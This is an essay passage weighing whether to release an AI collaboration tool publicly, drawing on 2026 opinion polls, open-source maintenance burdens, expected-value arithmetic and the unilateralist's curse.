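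These trends contrast with the UK experiment, in which using ChatGPT made people more favourable. The two findings are compatible if people like the tool they use but grow more worried about what other people and companies will do with AI. News coverage may also have mattered more than personal experience, since many people heard the warnings before they had used a chatbot.

The sequence of events can't show how much ChatGPT's release caused, because GPT-4 came out less than four months later, researchers were publicly warning about AI, and models were improving anyway. Isolating the release's effect would require knowing what investors and governments would have done without it. Even then, someone would have to weigh an extra billion dollars of investment, which supports Leake's argument, against a declaration signed by 28 governments, which supports the draft's.

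ChatGPT was also far more visible than most tools will be. A tool probably needs a large audience to improve public understanding, but it may do harm even if only one engineer pays attention to it.

### The advances of 2026

People were again both enthusiastic and concerned as AI agents became much more capable in 2026. Codex and ChatGPT Work reached tens of millions of weekly users between them, so people who saw what agents could do were eager to use them. Yet the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June poll of 1,007 likely US voters, found that 56% were more concerned than excited about the growth of AI and 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, which may have influenced its choice of questions. But Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) also found overwhelming support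 for regulation in both parties that month, during a dispute between Anthropic and the US government over the safety of a new model.

Some of this caution came before the year's most publicised advances. In February, two months before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, Change Research surveyed 1,741 registered voters for *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026). Most preferred rules for AI even if the United States might lose its lead. The polls asked different questions, so they can't show whether concern rose between February and June. Voters also had more immediate reasons for caution than fear of catastrophe. An Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) survey in February and March found that 49% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, and 41% of those with jobs worried about losing work or hours to AI.

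Company leaders also shifted. After Amodei called for pacing the frontier in September, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk voiced support, according to Fudenberg and Koh. Later that month, President Trump and leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The company leaders had known what their own models could do long before the public did, so a public tool is unlikely to have convinced them. It may have helped indirectly by making voters more receptive.

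The events of 2026 also support part of Soares's objection. Belief had spread faster than plans for acting on it, and three years after the survey, employees of the leading companies were still asking for help developing ways to slow down.

Fear of AI can also make officials hurry. If they think it is powerful enough to decide which country leads the world, they may conclude that they can't let a rival have it first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that this reasoning could lead them to tolerate a more than 10% risk of losing control of AI. It notes that critics of regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the danger of losing ground. It also predicts that racing would encourage secrecy, which would make it harder to debate the risks in public.

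### Showing an ability without sharing the tool

A builder can tell people about an AI ability without releasing the tool that reveals it. For example, the builder could test the same model on the same tasks in an ordinary chat window and in the new tool, then publish both scores. If the model completes 30% of the tasks in the chat window and 60% in the tool, people learn how much more it can do than its chat score shows, without learning how the tool works. Anthropic did something similar when it published Mythos Preview's test results while restricting access to the model.

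People on either side of the release debate could accept this method. It addresses the draft's concern about discourse lag, and it keeps the program away from the capabilities researchers Leake worries about. It also avoids the effect in the UK experiment, where people who found AI helpful became less concerned about it. The method still carries a risk, because AI companies can infer from a large difference between the scores that there is something worth looking for. But the scores reveal less than a video of the screen, which might give away the whole design.

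When a builder demonstrates a tool without releasing it, the main loss is that outsiders can't check the result. Suppose the tool produces something impressive in only 10% of sessions. A builder who records 20 sessions has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of getting at least one good video, so sceptics would be right to ignore it. Reporting every attempt helps, and letting sceptics choose the tasks helps more, because the builder can't then select problems that suit the tool. An independent evaluator could also test the tool under an agreement not to share the code, but everyone else would have to trust the evaluator.

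Other losses are harder to repair. If a tool is only demonstrated, safety researchers can't use it in their own work, and nobody outside the project can improve it or discover uses and faults that its builder missed. Users also learn things they couldn't learn from test scores, such as the feel for language models that janus got from steering GPT-3.

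## What a release costs and how to decide under uncertainty

Publishing a tool avoids these losses but takes work. *(draft) Cyborg software should be open (?)* presents two options: develop and share such tools as much and as soon as possible if cyborgism reduces existential risk, or skip the "massive effort" of preparing the code for strangers if it doesn't.

The second branch combines two different cases. If the tool has no effect on risk, publishing it wastes the builder's time but does no harm. If it raises risk, the builder should keep it private even if publishing took no work. To tell these cases apart, the builder could imagine a friend offering to do all the work. That would remove the objection to publishing a harmless tool, but not one that raises risk. Coding agents can now do nearly all of this work, so effort is a weaker reason not to publish than it was in 2024.

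The first branch's conclusion is also hasty. Cyborgism as a whole could reduce risk while one particular program raised it. Even if the program reduces risk, "as much and as soon as possible" doesn't follow, because lending it to a few safety researchers might bring much of the benefit with less danger. The author also has to choose without knowing which branch applies.

The author disliked the work of releasing software and so was tempted to conclude that the tool wouldn't help, but also needed something to show donors, which was a motive to conclude the opposite. Neither interest is evidence about risk, and there's no reason to expect them to cancel out. A private demonstration might satisfy donors without a release. Even after a release, donations may not cover the tool's upkeep. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports a warning that many projects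 lack reliable funding for it.

### The work before and after publication

Some of the work of releasing a tool comes before publication. The draft's program can load parts of a prompt by running any code the user writes, which is convenient for an author who wrote all the code. But if strangers exchange templates, one could contain code that reads private files, so the author would have to add and test safeguards. The program also has to run on other people's computers, and somebody has to explain how to use it.

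AI has made this stage faster. *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* (Carter, 2026) reports on a Linux Foundation survey of open-source developers, in which contributors estimated that AI cut the time they spent writing code by 58%. But 21% said highly complex tasks took longer with AI, and rewriting a tangled personal program for strangers may well be such a task.

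After publication, users ask questions, report faults and propose changes. A maintainer, someone responsible for the project, decides whether to accept each change. AI saves time for the person proposing the change, but the maintainer still has to check it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes how contributors' gains can shift the work of checking to maintainers.

Suppose a release takes 60 hours of writing and then 5 hours a week of reviewing. AI cuts the writing by 58%, to about 25 hours. It also cuts the time to review each proposal by 26%, the saving that maintainers in the survey reported for evaluating proposals. If the number of proposals stays the same, reviewing falls to 3.7 hours a week. If AI doubles the number, reviewing rises to 7.4 hours a week. Over 50 weeks, that adds 120 hours of reviewing, far more than the 35 saved on writing.

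Contributions have increased, though not everywhere. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller et al., 2026) analysed 294 widely used projects and found that pull requests increased in 2025 while the share that maintainers accepted fell. For people who contributed only once, the acceptance rate was 18% lower than earlier trends predicted. The comparison attributes any change after the start of 2025 to AI, so its estimates may include the effects of other causes. Some projects have responded by accepting contributions only from people they invite.

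AI slop seems to be concentrated in large projects. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the Linux Foundation's 234 respondents estimated that slop made up about a quarter of incoming pull requests, and close to a third in projects with more than 50 contributors. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests that maintainers had explicitly marked as slop, and found 1,786 in only 76 projects. Two of those projects accounted for 42% of the total, and the median affected project had four or five.

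The second method misses every bad contribution that a maintainer closed without calling it slop, so it probably understates the problem. The survey relies on estimates from people who chose to answer. Still, both suggest that a hobbyist's writing tool would receive far less slop than a famous library.

Having AI review the contributions doesn't necessarily reduce the total work. In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026) studied what happened when projects adopted GitHub's AI reviewer in 2025. Pull requests rose sharply at first. People later submitted fewer, but automated accounts, most of which follow fixed rules for routine updates, kept submitting more. Maintainers handled people's changes faster and automated ones more slowly, and their overall burden grew.

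### Security reports

Security reports can take even more time. In January 2026, curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations, stopped paying for reports of security flaws. By then, according to Afroz and colleagues, AI-generated reports had reduced the share of valid reports from about one in six to one in twenty or thirty.

The slop then largely stopped, but the work of assessing reports continued. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), a set of slides from October, describes large numbers of good reports that each take hours or days to assess and rarely include a fix. It also quotes a security company's example in which an AI scan cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Checking them at half an hour each would cost $128,000, or about $400 for every dollar spent on the scan.

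Other projects have had similar trouble. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* reports that the team behind OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, went from getting about nine security messages a month to about 70. At two hours each, 70 messages would take 140 hours a month, nearly a full-time job. In May, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called its security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because people using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026).

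The people who find flaws can do more of the checking. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Most small projects can't expect that kind of help, though most also attract less scrutiny than curl. Even so, a flaw in a collaboration tool could seriously harm a small number of people, because the tool may handle unpublished research and the access keys that let it charge model use to the user's account.

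A builder can also decline most of this work. Socketteer published Loom with a warning that it was unstable and poorly documented, and a builder can state that nobody will answer questions or review contributions. The "massive effort" in the draft is therefore needed to serve strangers well, but not to publish at all. Without that effort, users have to find and fix faults themselves.

The main drawback of a well-supported release may be that it leaves a safety researcher less time for research. Using AI may not make up for the lost time. Carter reports that only 16% of developers used the time AI saved them to spend fewer hours on open source. Most put at least some of it into repairing old shortcuts in the code (66%) or adding features (63%). A researcher who starts maintaining a popular tool could likewise put the saved time into improving it and have no more time for alignment.

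### Documentation decides who can use a tool

Documentation takes time to write, and it affects who can use the tool. Newcomers usually start with the README, a file that introduces the program. *Towards Bridging Language Gaps in OSS with LLM-Driven Documentation Translation* (2025) examines README translations and the use of language models to produce them. A translated README can make the tool usable for people who can't read the original, without any change to the program.

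Leaving out documentation therefore saves effort and also acts as one of the soft barriers discussed earlier, and it is just as poorly targeted. This barrier is also getting weaker. In the Linux Foundation survey, 71% of contributors said AI had made them more willing to work on unfamiliar code or in unfamiliar languages. A coding agent can also often work out how to install a program by reading its source.

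Writing a guide can also save work later. A guide that takes 20 hours to write and saves half an hour of help per new user breaks even at 40 users. If AI reduces the writing to 8 hours, it breaks even at 16. For a tool with five users who all know the builder, answering questions individually takes less time.

AI agents already write a lot of documentation. *Who Writes the Docs in SE 3.0?* (Yamasaki, Joshua and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,997 pull requests classified as documentation work and found that agents had written 1,478. This count overstates the agents' share of actual documentation, because 29% of their pull requests changed no documentation file. The sample also came from projects that use agents.

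Yamasaki and colleagues then looked at 119 files that a person had edited after an agent. In 41 of them, the person deleted nothing, which could mean that the agents' work was good or that nobody had checked it carefully. Documentation can also fall out of date when the program changes. *Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) links this problem to more faults and higher maintenance costs. A guide with wrong instructions might lead to more questions than no guide.

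A builder could also limit the guide to a detailed walkthrough for comparing alignment proposals. Capabilities researchers could still adapt the tool, so this would restrain them very little. But it would save safety researchers time and take less work than documenting every use.

### Weighing benefit, harm and effort

The draft's conditional asks whether the tool reduces risk. A builder who can't tell could estimate the chance of each outcome and combine them into an expected value. Suppose an open release has a 0.5 chance of lowering risk by 2 units, a 0.3 chance of raising it by 3 units and a 0.2 chance of changing nothing. The effort costs as much as 0.2 units of risk, for example because it takes time from other safety work. The expected value is

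0.5 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 − 0.2 = −0.1

so the builder shouldn't publish, even though the tool is more likely to help than to harm. If the chance of harm is 0.2 and the chance of no effect is 0.3, the value becomes 1 − 0.6 − 0.2 = +0.2, and the builder should publish.

The table keeps the chance of benefit at 0.5 and the effort at 0.2, but varies the chance of harm and the size of both effects.

| Size of the benefit and harm | 0.2 chance of harm | 0.3 chance of harm | 0.4 chance of harm |
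|---|---|---|---|
| One hundredth | −0.196 | −0.199 | −0.202 |
| As in the example | +0.2 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| A hundred times | +39.8 | +9.8 | −20.2 |

Publishing a tool that matters very little isn't worth the effort, whatever the chance of harm. For a tool that matters a great deal, the effort hardly counts, and the decision depends almost entirely on whether the chance of harm is above or below one third. At one third, a possible harm of 3 units cancels the expected benefit of 1.

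If the draft is right that good interfaces draw out a huge amount of hidden ability, its author's tool could belong in the bottom row. In that case, not wanting to write documentation is a bad reason to keep it private, and needing donations is a bad reason to publish it. If the tool belongs in the top row, the author can act on either reason without much effect on the world.

Nobody can estimate the chance of harm precisely enough to choose between the columns. In the earlier shortfall example, a small increase in how much the tool sped up capabilities research made a neutral tool harmful. A builder can still use the calculation to find which assumption the decision depends on, and then look for evidence about it.

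The builder could also consider a limited release. Suppose lending the tool to ten safety researchers brings half the benefit (1 unit) and a tenth of the harm (0.3 units), with half the effort. With the original chances, its value is 0.5 × 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 − 0.1 = +0.31. A builder who considers only publishing (−0.1) and doing nothing (0) would miss the best option. Limited release has the highest value here because of the assumption that ten people can provide half the benefit. That might be true of a research tool, but not of one meant to change public opinion.

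### When several people can release the same thing

Careful estimates by individual builders can still produce bad decisions overall. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers groups in which any member can act alone and all members want to do what is best for the world. Each member estimates the value of acting, and some estimates are too high. If each acts whenever their own estimate is positive, the most optimistic member decides for everybody, so harmful acts happen too often, a problem the paper calls the unilateralist's curse.

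One example is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have done it, but it was a landowner named Thomas Austin who imported a dozen or two in 1859, thinking a few rabbits would do little harm. They multiplied into one of the country's worst pests.

In their model, each person's estimate is the true value plus a random error. Suppose five builders have similar tools, the true value of releasing one is −1, and the builders' errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A builder favours release only if their error is greater than +1, which happens about 16% of the time. The chance that all five hold back is 0.84⁵, or about 42%, so the chance that at least one releases is about 58%. With ten builders it rises to 82%, even if none of them is selfish or biased towards release.

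Real builders' errors probably aren't independent, because builders read the same forums and follow the same arguments. If all five made exactly the same error, the chance of a harmful release would stay at 16%. The curse also doesn't apply to a tool that only one person could build, but a builder rarely knows how many others have something similar.

Bostrom and colleagues propose several remedies, including sharing information and reasoning before deciding. That is difficult here because describing a tool can give away the idea, and the builders may not know about each other.

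A second remedy is for each person to assume that, if their decision matters, they are probably the most optimistic member of the group, and so to act only if their estimate is well above zero. When true values vary around zero as widely as the errors in people's estimates do, the best threshold is 0.54 for two people and 1 for four. With four builders and a true value of −1, a threshold of 1 reduces the chance of a harmful release from 50% to about 9%. But it also means that a release with a true value of +1 happens about 94% of the time instead of almost always.

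People who can't agree can also let the group decide. If the five builders held a majority vote, they would approve the harmful release only about 3% of the time. A builder who can't organise a vote could try to predict the result and follow it. Bostrom and colleagues summarise this as "comply in action, defy in thought", because a person can go along with the group while still believing it is wrong.

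However, the choice of voters can bias the result. Bostrom and colleagues point out that people who thought a project was a bad idea may never have acquired the means to carry it out, so a vote among those who can act may lean towards acting. Someone who thought collaboration tools were dangerous, for example, probably wouldn't have built one. A builder should therefore also ask people who have no tool of their own, as Cotra did when asking risk specialists about Open Philanthropy's funding.

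A safety group that requires everyone to agree before a release would have the opposite problem and hold back too many good tools. If five people share control of a tool and each can veto its release, there is a 58% chance that at least one of them will block a release whose true value is +1. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse.

Bostrom and colleagues also raise a historical objection to their own principle, which is that much progress came from people who acted against the wishes of almost everyone around them. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among those with access to them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* cites this record as evidence against the principle. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies discouraged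 independent action so strongly that the curse may have partly corrected for it. The second reply doesn't help a builder much in a field where publishing software is normal and earns respect.

Forethought counts the same freedom to act alone as an advantage for people speeding up protective applications. The curse is therefore a reason to ask for more evidence before acting alone, but it doesn't rule out doing so.

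Christiano responded to this kind of objection in 2023. He agreed that small groups shouldn't act alone against the consensus about a risk. But he believed most AI safety researchers supported sharing information about what models can do, and said he would become more sceptical if he learned that a majority in some relevant community opposed it.

He also denied that withholding was a safe default. He thought that trying to limit public understanding of AI "could easily have catastrophic consequences", so people had to compare the harms and benefits of both publishing and withholding. This is a good reply to someone who counts only the harm from publishing, but it is weaker support for publishing a tool, because the consensus he had in mind was about information.

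### Testing a tool before publishing it

A builder who waits can still publish a tool later, but publishing can't be undone. Anthropic sent legal notices and still couldn't remove every copy of Claude Code's source. Bostrom and colleagues say irreversibility makes the unilateralist's curse worse, because nobody can undo the most optimistic person's mistake.

Their account of the physicist Joseph Rotblat shows how a judgment can change after a disclosure. In 1939 Rotblat realised that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project, but the work continued.

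This is a reason to start with a small trial. In the first expected-value example, publishing immediately was worth −0.1. Suppose a trial costs 0.1 and reveals half of the cases in which the tool would be harmful, and the builder publishes in all other cases. The chance of a harmful release falls from 0.3 to 0.15, and the builder has to do the work of publishing only 85% of the time. The value is then

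0.5 × 2 − 0.15 × 3 − 0.85 × 0.2 − 0.1 = +0.28

A trial doesn't have to be very accurate to be worthwhile, but even catching half the harmful cases may be optimistic, because the greatest danger comes from people outside the trial. Ten safety researchers can show whether the tool saves them time and whether they use it for conceptual work or mainly for ordinary programming, but not what an AI company would do with it. One of them could also leak the tool, which would turn the trial into an open release.

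Waiting also means that safety researchers outside the trial have to work without the tool and that the public learns later what models can do. If the delay left the possible harm unchanged but removed more than 28% of the benefit, the trial would be worth less than never publishing. The lost months also can't be recovered, and they matter most if dangerous systems arrive before the safety work is finished.

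Delaying a release matters less when others would soon build the same tool. Waiting might also save the builder work, since next year's coding agents should be better at testing and documentation.

A delay is easier to justify if it has a purpose and an end. In mid-1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. They met at Asilomar in February 1975 and agreed on guidelines for continuing. Before the trial begins, a builder can likewise set a date for the decision and write down which results would favour publishing the tool, keeping it within the group or abandoning it.
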